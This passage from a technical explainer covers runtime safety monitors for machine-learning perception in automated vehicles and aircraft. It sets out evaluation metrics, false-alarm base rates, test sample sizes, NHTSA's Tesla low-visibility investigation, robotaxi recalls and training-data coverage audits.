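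Engineers can allow for inaccurate measurements by adding a margin. If the estimate of d may be 5 m too high, the car must start braking at an estimated 80 m instead of 75 m. In the fog example, that uses up the entire 0.17 s. But no reasonable margin helps if the network misses the obstacle altogether.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) gives automated vehicles a second source of perception. Several learned models normally interpret the scene, and a "function monitor" excludes any that are inconsistent with the rest. When an "anomaly monitor" detects an unusual scene, the vehicle records it for retraining and can fall back on a separate perception path that uses no learned components. A simpler path may be good enough to stop for an obstacle, but it gives the vehicle less information for choosing a way around it. Fog can weaken both laser scanners and cameras, so different software does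 not make the two paths fully independent.

The monitor can also use information separate from the network's input and output. Torfah and colleagues suggest basing the taxiing monitor on the weather and time of day rather than the camera images or the network's output. Such a monitor could switch the network off in heavy rain even if the network's estimates looked normal, but it would miss failures unrelated to the conditions it measures.

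Redundancy also adds parts that can fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the logic for switching between redundant systems, such as a voting scheme, has its own failure modes, and that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect them.

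## How well do monitors perform in tests?

A useful test of a monitor measures how much safer the monitor makes the system and how much of the system's work it prevents. Detection scores such as AUROC measure neither directly, so researchers have developed others.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures. In the simplest version, the network is either right or wrong on each of n test inputs, and all errors count equally:

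- safety gain SG = wrong outputs rejected / n
- residual hazard RH = wrong outputs accepted / n
- availability cost AC = right outputs rejected / n

SG and RH add up to the network's error rate. The monitor's recall is SG divided by the error rate, and its false-alarm rate is AC divided by the share of outputs that are correct. For example, if three of seven outputs are wrong and the monitor rejects two of those and one correct output, SG is 2/7, and RH and AC are each 1/7.

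The general version replaces these counts with the consequences of each output. Let S be the safety that follows from an output and M the progress the system makes on its task. Averaged over all inputs,

SG = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor),
RH = S(with a perfect network) − S(with monitor),
AC = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

Engineers can give more weight to mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign than to misreading a limit of 30 as 20. A monitor's safety gain is negative if its interventions cause more harm than they prevent.

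AUROC does not account for these consequences. It also summarises all possible thresholds, although a vehicle uses only one, and it does not depend on how rare errors are. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) compares four monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator. The monitors had to recognise frames recorded less than three seconds before a collision. Two of them, time-to-collision and RSS (a set of safe-distance rules), use the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. SelfOracle measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the camera image. The researchers' own FusionMonitor learns from the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules. The table shows results for cars cutting in on a highway, where 2.7% of test frames preceded a collision.

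| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms | Precision at 5% false alarms | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 0.71 | 23% | 13% | 0% |
| RSS | 0.69 | 32% | 16% | 11% |
| SelfOracle | 0.78 | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| FusionMonitor | 0.87 | 47% | 20% | 18% |

RSS had the lowest AUROC but slightly higher recall than SelfOracle at both false-alarm rates. FusionMonitor was the best of the four, but it missed more than half of the dangerous frames at the 5% false-alarm rate, and four out of five frames it flagged were safe. It did better at an intersection, with an AUROC of 0.97 and a recall of 76% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

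### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to test monitors for the runway-finding network. They fine-tuned a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, after removing training images from outside the approach cone. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew a box whose overlap with the true one was less than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. By this strict standard, the network erred on 20.2% of the images.

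Three monitors worked in series:

1. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone.
2. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges, compared with the training images.
3. The model-scope monitor checked whether values from the network's last layer lay inside boxes built from its correct detections.

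The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the error rate among the images that each setup accepted.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
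| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut missed errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1%. Each monitor catches errors that the others miss, as Dario and colleagues stress, but most of the reduction comes from rejecting so many images, 40.8% in total. Rejecting the same share at random would have cut missed errors by 8.2 percentage points, compared with the actual 9.7. The runway positions that the aircraft did receive were wrong almost as often as before.

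The availability cost somewhat overstates the harm because it counts rejected images from outside the approach cone when the network happens to be right. An ODD monitor should reject those images anyway.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the alterations. Three of the 15 results show the range.

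| Alteration | Network's error rate | OOD monitor: RH / AC | Model-scope monitor: RH / AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.000 / 0.384 | 0.486 / 0.154 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.326 / 0.108 |

The OOD monitor missed no errors on strongly blurred images because it rejected every image (its safety gain of 0.616 and availability cost of 0.384 add up to 1). It also rejected every image under four other alterations. In strong fog it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues consider such caution acceptable because these conditions are rare and the ODD excludes fog. Medium frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate and both monitors missed most of the errors.

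The paper concludes that systems with these monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use. The out-of-distribution monitor was deliberately simple, so a more capable one might perform better, but the experiment does not show by how much.

### Counting accidents instead of images

Ferreira and colleagues point out that engineers can replay the same scenario in a simulator with and without the monitor and compare the results. Guerin and colleagues did this in the CARLA simulator, using a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if bounding boxes appeared in implausible ways.

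| What the test counts | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Judged on single images, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with little downside. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car spent 80% less time driving. The downside was much larger over whole runs because an emergency stop ended the run, so one early false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time. The accident figure is rough because only about eight of the 53 runs led to an accident without the monitor.

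False alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for emergency drone landings. It caught 80% of the unsafe landing zones that the network proposed. But the safety gain was only 0.108 when they scored the zone the drone finally chose, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left only worse options.

*AutoAgent0*, a recent study, compares driving systems on 80 pairs of simulated routes with moving traffic. A learned planner completed 63.8% of the routes successfully. Adding RSS braking lowered this to 55.6%, and adding a monitor that slowed the car when the planner was uncertain lowered it to 46.3%. In one example, another braking method avoided the immediate danger, but the car then stalled until time ran out. The study's own system, which looks for a safe way to continue, reached 83.8%. The same people built that system and adapted the competing methods, which may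 favour it.

A separate test in the same study measured the effect of the monitoring. Checking each planned path against safety rules cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but lowered route success from 63.4% to 60.0%.

Sometimes the response to an alarm costs more than it saves. *RESCUE* calculates the false-alarm rate at which stopping a robot arm and restarting its task stops being worthwhile. In one set of simulated tasks, 13.7% of attempts failed, and each failure wasted time worth 0.227 of a reset. A false alarm cost one reset plus a new attempt, about 1.297 resets in total. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of

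(0.137 × 0.227) / (0.863 × 1.297) ≈ 2.8%.

A real monitor that checked whether the arm was still moving caught 88% of the failures, but caught them later. Its false-alarm rate was 7.3%, above the break-even rate of 1.0%, so the robot would have done better without it. This calculation counts only time. If failures could injure someone or break equipment, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

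### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

These tests contain far more failures than normal operation should. If p is the share of frames with a failure, d the share of failures detected and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. The network fails on one frame in 100,000, and the monitor detects 95% of failures with a 1% false-alarm rate. In an average hour there are 0.36 failures, 0.34 real alarms and 360 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

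For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 frames. Improving detection from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real.

Computer security researchers faced this problem earlier. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces the argument to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting network intrusions. Two decades after Axelsson's paper, most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, though a few had rates as low as one in a thousand.

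At realistic failure rates, a much smaller share of alarms would be correct than in the driving tests. In the highway test, one in five of FusionMonitor's alarms was correct. If only one frame in 100,000 preceded a collision, the same recall and false-alarm rate would mean that about one alarm in 10,600 was correct.

### Combining alarms over time

A system can reduce false alarms by acting only after several alarms in a row. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, three successive frames would all give false alarms with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, if false alarms were independent. At 36,000 frames an hour, that would happen about once every 28 hours. However, waiting for three alarms delays the response by at least 0.2 seconds and misses failures that last only one or two frames.

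In practice, successive frames are correlated, because the shadow that triggers one false alarm is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose false alarms still affect 1% of frames, but each has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. There would then be 36 runs of false alarms an hour, lasting 10 frames on average, and 81% of them would last at least three frames. A monitor that waits for three alarms in a row would intervene falsely 29 times an hour, compared with once every 28 hours if frames were independent.

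Missed detections also persist. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car that a lidar-based detector tracks for some time, loses for three frames and then finds again. If the detector misses an object 5% of the time and the misses are independent, the tracker should calculate a 0.11 probability that the car still exists. Allowing for persistent misses raises this to 0.875. A tracker designed for independent misses may therefore drop a car that is still there.

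Long gaps in detection are more dangerous than frequent short ones. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car could avoid a collision even with a poor detector if it never went long without detecting the other vehicle.

Cheng and colleagues compared how often monitors detected collisions when one alarm was enough and when ten in a row were required. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, SelfOracle raised at least one alarm before 97% of the highway collisions, compared with 81% for FusionMonitor. But the three seconds before each collision contained about 59 frames. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would raise at least one alarm in 95% of such windows (1 − 0.95⁵⁹), so a single alarm is weak evidence that a monitor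 does better than chance. When ten alarms in a row were required, SelfOracle's detection rate fell to 12% and FusionMonitor's to 35%. At the intersection, FusionMonitor still detected 72% of collisions under the same rule.

Combining different monitors can catch more collisions in time than using one alone. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested navigation monitors in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with the main measure fixed in advance. Braking could have prevented 309 collisions. A "stress" alarm gave timely warning of 213 of these, and a set of 15 distance-based detectors did so for 146. Together they warned of 231, leaving 78 with no timely warning. Each was set to a 10% false-alarm rate, so using both could mean false alarms in up to 20% of harmless scenarios.

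### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

Developers must set the threshold before they know what the monitor will encounter. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* tested how much this matters, using four detectors on six image classifiers and nine threats, which were new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. For each threat, the study tuned the threshold on different sets of images and then measured how well the monitor separated the classifier's right outputs from its wrong ones.

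Thresholds worked best when tuned on familiar images plus examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Adding the eight other threats to the tuning data made the results worse, because the scores of right and wrong outputs spread out and the best threshold for the mixture suited none of the threats well. Once the tuning data included the other threats, adding the one the monitor would face made no significant difference.

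If developers do not know the threat, the study recommends tuning on familiar images alone and maximising the g-mean,

√(recall × share of right outputs accepted).

A monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1 but accepts no correct outputs, so its g-mean is 0. Choosing the threshold that maximises the g-mean therefore avoids rejecting everything, which maximising the F1 score sometimes led to. It also gave a better balance between rejecting wrong outputs and accepting correct ones than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct outputs.

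However, the g-mean does not account for how rare failures are. A monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a g-mean of 0.92, higher than the 0.89 of a monitor with 80% recall and a 0.01% false-alarm rate. At 10 frames a second, the first would raise 3,600 false alarms an hour and the second about four. A vehicle's developers would do better to fix a tolerable number of false alarms per hour and then maximise recall. The study also compares tuning methods by rank, which shows which method tends to win but not by how much.

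### How many failures a test needs

A low miss rate is hard to demonstrate because only failures provide evidence about it. Suppose a monitor catches all of n independent failures. If its true miss rate were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on q of about 3/n. Catching 300 out of 300 therefore supports a miss rate below about 1%. One miss among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and the developers would then need about 473 failures in total, with no further misses, to support 1%.

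At 0.36 failures an hour, collecting 300 takes more than 800 hours of driving, and someone must find the failures that raised no alarm. The failures must also be independent, because 300 bad frames from one foggy trip may provide little more evidence than one failure. When *RESCUE* accounted for many of its test episodes being variants of ten basic tasks, the confidence interval for one monitor's cost became more than twice as wide.

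Simulation produces failures faster, but a low average miss rate can hide a weakness. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), an emergency-braking monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead (0.05%). All 75 occurred when the car approached a stationary vehicle slowly, so the miss rate in stop-and-go traffic could be much higher. The same set of simulations included only 18 cases in which the car did not need to brake. The monitor braked in four of them, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate from 9% to 45%. In another set, with 71,497 such cases, the false-alarm rate was 1.1%.

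Developers can also search for scenarios that the monitor gets wrong and retrain it on them. Cheng and colleagues did this for FusionMonitor, and its recall at a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 40% on highway scenarios it had previously missed. Such a search finds weaknesses efficiently, but the miss rate on the scenarios it finds is not an estimate of the miss rate on the road.

Even a monitor that misses only 1% of errors may miss far too many. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates how often a perception system can miss a vehicle ahead without causing serious accidents more often than human drivers do. Under worst-case assumptions about speed and traffic, the limit is one severe miss in 20,000 hours. The academic perception system in the study had 17 frames with severe misses in 5,040 seconds, or about 12 an hour. For a monitor alone to bring that system within the limit, it would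 have to catch all but about one in 240,000 errors, and demonstrating this would require it to catch over 700,000 independent failures in a row. Commercial systems with several kinds of sensor should start much closer to the limit, so the monitor would have less to do, but failures would also take longer to collect.

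## What have failures on public roads shown about monitoring?

Public roads produce failures that nobody planned as tests, but outsiders learn of them mainly through crash reports, recalls and investigations. The most detailed public record of a monitor in use concerns Tesla. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's cars warn drivers in time when the cameras' view is poor.

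### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It perceives the road through cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and alert the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, citing four crashes. By March 2026 it had counted nine. One killed a pedestrian, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes, and another injured someone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately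 before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The perception system and its monitor failed together in the conditions for which Tesla had built the monitor. The public documents don't explain how the monitor computes its score, so it's unclear whether it scored the images incorrectly or its threshold was too high.

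Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This claim is weak because an earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it. The analysis also gives no reason to expect a different outcome in the other six. NHTSA had concerns about both the original and updated monitors when it opened the next stage, an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

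There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Of the nine cases, two came from Tesla and seven from mandatory crash reports or the media, and none came from a vehicle owner's complaint. The engineering analysis will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

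### What the regulator asked Tesla to measure

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, it asks for the time

1. from when the obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it,
2. from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage,
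3. from first detection until the driver receives an alert,
4. from the alert until the system disengages.

For every crash, Tesla must also give the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and the speed at impact.

Identifying which part of the system to fix would require the delay at each stage, not just the total. Suppose the system takes 2 seconds to recognise a dust cloud and 1 more to issue an alert, and the driver then needs 3 seconds to look up and brake. At 30 m/s, the car travels 180 m before it starts to slow. A faster detector could save at most 60 m. The driver's response accounts for the largest share, 90 m, and depends partly on how noticeable the alert is. NHTSA therefore asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

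Other requests resemble the evaluations that researchers publish for their own monitors. The agency wants the thresholds and the numbers of true alarms, false alarms, missed detections and true negatives for two versions that Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also wants the sizes of the data sets used to train and test them, the number of examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. This is close to a data audit, because it could show, for instance, that the training set contained very few dust clouds, which could be one reason for the missed detections.

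Tesla must also describe every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and report whether missed detections rose as a result. If they did, these changes may have caused some of the late warnings, though no public evidence establishes this yet.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of cameras without radar. The title suggests that radar helped, but the document is not public.

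Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Even if that is right, the technique would probably help less with dust or thick fog, which block light from the scene before it reaches the camera. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and the company has claimed in a post that the system can drive in whiteouts. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise. NHTSA asks whether such claims imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believes them may be slower to respond to an alert, which would make the driver a weaker fallback, no matter how good the detector is. When the agency upgraded the investigation, Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg News's request for comment.

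Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation still appears to be open, with no recall so far. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) treated it as ongoing on 5 December 2026, but the article is machine-written and so is only weak evidence. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but opening one is not a finding that the cars are defective.

### Conditions that robotaxis failed to recognise

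Because a robotaxi has no driver to warn, its software has to recognise a bad situation and respond to it, sometimes with help from remote staff. When a company recalls this software, it files a defect report with NHTSA and usually updates the cars over the air. These filings are short, but they give dates and a sequence of events.

Amazon's Zoox recalled the software on its 105 robotaxis in July 2026 because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on 20 June an empty car met smoke that hid an active fire scene. Firefighters had not yet placed cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it reversed. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events.

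Zoox describes its fix as an enhancement of an existing ability to detect smoke, so the software already had some form of smoke detection at the time of the incident. The filing does not explain why that detection failed, or whether the car braked because of the smoke or because of something it detected behind the smoke. The case was one of several. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the top US auto safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

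Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a larger problem with roadworks. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 times its cars entered freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction.

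Waymo attributes the May events to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If a car does not recognise the cones, it needs better perception or a monitor that detects the perception failure. Driving through cones it has recognised is a planning fault, which a check on its planned path might catch. The filing does not include how many of the seven cars had each fault.

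The remedy addresses both, and gives the car a second chance to detect a construction zone after entering it. Waymo planned for this detection in the first version of its filing, in June. The updated software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so a car that fails to detect the zone at the cones need not continue at full speed. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to assist. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but has published no figures on how reliably the new check works.

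### Conditions that they recognised and mishandled

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The monitoring worked, but the fallback was too weak. As an interim measure, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

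Failures around school buses are more instructive because the fault was in the car's reasoning about what it had seen. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars which had stopped, or were stopping, for such a bus could set off again too early. The software had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it sometimes determined that the waiting car was in the way and should move.

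A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have had little reason to raise an alarm, since a school bus is a familiar object and the car was already responding to it. A written rule fits the fault much better:

stationary until (lights off and stop arm retracted).

This is an ordinary "until" rule if it applies from the moment the car stops, and a shield could have used it to block the restart. The shield would still have depended on the car continuing to perceive the lights and the arm correctly. The filing does not mention whether the software had such a check.

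Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known instance of the behaviour on 22 September 2025, soon after the release had reached most cars. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the fix reached the last car on 17 November, eight weeks after that first event. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Fleet monitoring can limit how long a fault lasts, but it cannot protect the first people who encounter it.

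The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing. According to a district letter described by The Robot Report, five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

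The query will examine what caused the later incidents. The cause could be the same reasoning error, a failure to see the stop arm, or something else, and each would call for a different monitor. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. But citations are an incomplete measure, because someone has to record the violation and issue the citation. Waymo's first known event did not lead to one.

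### What public records leave out

Crash records mostly contain a monitor's failures, because a timely warning tends to prevent the crash. Suppose every dangerous loss of visibility ends in a crash unless the driver is warned in time. A monitor that warns in time in 99% of 900 such cases leaves nine crashes, as does one that warns in time in 10% of 10 cases. Tesla's nine crashes are compatible with either rate and any rate in between, so they can't be used to calculate how often the monitor fails. They do establish that it can fail in ordinary glare and dust, which is reason enough to investigate.

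False alarms are even harder to find. A driver who gets a needless visibility warning has no crash to report. Needless braking is more noticeable, and drivers' complaints can prompt an investigation, but the investigation may reveal little about any particular monitor. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA ended a four-year inquiry into unexpected deceleration because it had found little demonstrated hazard. That inquiry was not about the visibility monitor, and its finding does not show that false alarms were rare.

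The number of failures is uncertain. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's public summary of the Waymo query withholds the total number of incidents as confidential. Severe crashes can also be missing from company data. In a letter on Tesla's crash statistics, the Office of Senator Markey points out that a car sends no data to Tesla's automated reporting system if the crash destroys its communication equipment, and that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

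The safety figures that companies publish describe whole vehicles. Waymo's safety chief told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If the comparison is fair, it is good evidence about the service, but it does not show how much monitors contribute compared with good perception, cautious planning or the choice of streets. Companies rarely describe individual monitors, and when they do, they do not give error rates. For example, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) mentions a separate, parallel system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, which is relevant to accidents like the Cruise crash. Zoox cites this system as a reason why a car is unlikely to drive off after hitting someone and losing track of them, but gives no figures for missed impacts or false alerts.

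In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for much of the missing information, including monthly mileage in each driving mode and counts of the monitor's true and false alarms. Tesla may request confidential treatment for its answers, so the agency could learn how well the monitor works without the public finding out.

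## How can one tell whether the training data cover the conditions of use?

A coverage audit counts how many records a data set holds for each condition in the operational design domain (ODD), and for combinations of conditions. NHTSA's request that Tesla count its training examples of fog, glare and airborne dust is a simple version. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Turn the ODD into measurable parameters and divide each into a few ranges, called bins.
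2. Tag every record with its bin for each parameter.
3. Count the records in each combination of bins.
4. Compare the counts with the expected use.
5. Decide what to collect, or narrow the ODD to what the data can cover.

### Counting the runway images

Six parameters describe the approach cone of the landing system. The table divides each into five equal bins.

| Parameter | Range | Bin width |
|---|---|---|
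| Distance along the track (nautical miles) | 0.08 to 3 | 0.58 |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | 0.32° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | 1.6° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | 4° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | 1.6° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | 4° |

An image taken 1.2 nautical miles out with 3° of roll goes into the second distance bin and the fourth roll bin. Weather is harder to bin, so Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into image properties such as brightness and contrast, for which developers can specify ranges.

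Five bins for each of six parameters make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, more than the 12,212 training images. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of those images (64%) lie inside the cone. Even if each of these fell in a different combination, about half the combinations would be empty. If the images were scattered evenly at random, about 60% would be empty, and filling every combination this way would take around 160,000 images. Adding parameters makes this worse because, as *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) points out, the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of bins.

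Bins of equal width aren't always sensible. The runway's apparent size changes by a factor of about eight within the nearest distance bin, compared with 1.2 within the farthest. Narrower bins close to the runway would show whether the data cover the full range of sizes there. Cappi and colleagues found few images in which the runway looks large, and they warn that this may bias the network at close range.

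Auditors also have to check how much of the training data fall within the conditions of use. Cappi and colleagues plotted the training positions and found that they spanned the whole cone, but this is compatible with 36% of the images lying outside it. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two separate measures from earlier work on driving scenarios, one for how much of the ODD the data cover and one for how much of the data fall into the listed categories.

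### Counting pairs instead

Combinatorial coverage is a compromise that checks small groups of parameters instead of all of them at once. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it for groups of t parameters as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ is the set of valid combinations and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in the data. The six flight parameters form 15 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 375 in total. One image counts towards 15 of them.

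| Parameters taken together | Combinations | Images per combination if 7,868 are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 375 | 315 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 63 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.5 |

Full coverage of pairs can still leave large gaps. Suppose a data set has four images: near, level and left of the centreline; near, banked and right; far, level and right; far, banked and left. Every pair of conditions appears, but half of the eight three-way combinations do not. If the network fails only when the aircraft is far away, banked and to the right, counting pairs will not reveal the failure.

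EASA's guidance nevertheless anticipates coverage of pairs, and there is some evidence that coverage helps. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier study in which the data set with greater coverage produced the better model. That result does not establish that covering pairs is enough for a safety-critical system.

A related measure is the share of combinations in the test or operating data that never appear in the training data. A value of 0 means that the training data contain all of them. Developers can compute this measure without listing every possible combination.

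### Removing combinations that do not matter

Many combinations are impossible or harmless. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) removed these before counting. Their example is VerticalCAS, a research system that tells an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid another. Its inputs are the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory.

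Their bins made 55,296,000 combinations. The other aircraft always flew level in their simulations, so they gave its vertical speed a single bin. They did the same for the previous advisory, which left 192,000 combinations. Next they excluded aircraft too far apart in altitude to meet in the time left. With τ seconds to go, the largest difference that matters is

h_max = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet,

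because the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 53.3 feet per second and a near-collision means coming within 100 feet. At 10 seconds, this gives 633 feet. Excluding aircraft that were already moving apart vertically reduced the total to 76,416.

The data set had 1.97 million rows but covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations (2.6%). The rows came from earlier experiments run for other purposes, and many rows from the same simulated encounter differ little. The audit produces a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can then simulate.

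Stefani and colleagues argue that their exclusions discard nothing relevant to safety, but this is doubtful for two of them. A network could advise an aircraft moving safely away to turn back towards the other one. The previous advisory is also an input to the network, so ignoring it means not testing whether the network changes its advisory at a bad moment. They do acknowledge that a covered combination has only been tried, and that the network may still get it wrong.

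### Completeness and representativeness

Completeness requires records across the whole ODD, while representativeness also requires the right proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measured the proportions in similar simulation data. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

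D = Σ P log(P / Q),

where P is the share of records a bin should have and Q is the share it does have. A perfect match gives 0, and they treat 0.5 or more as a failure.

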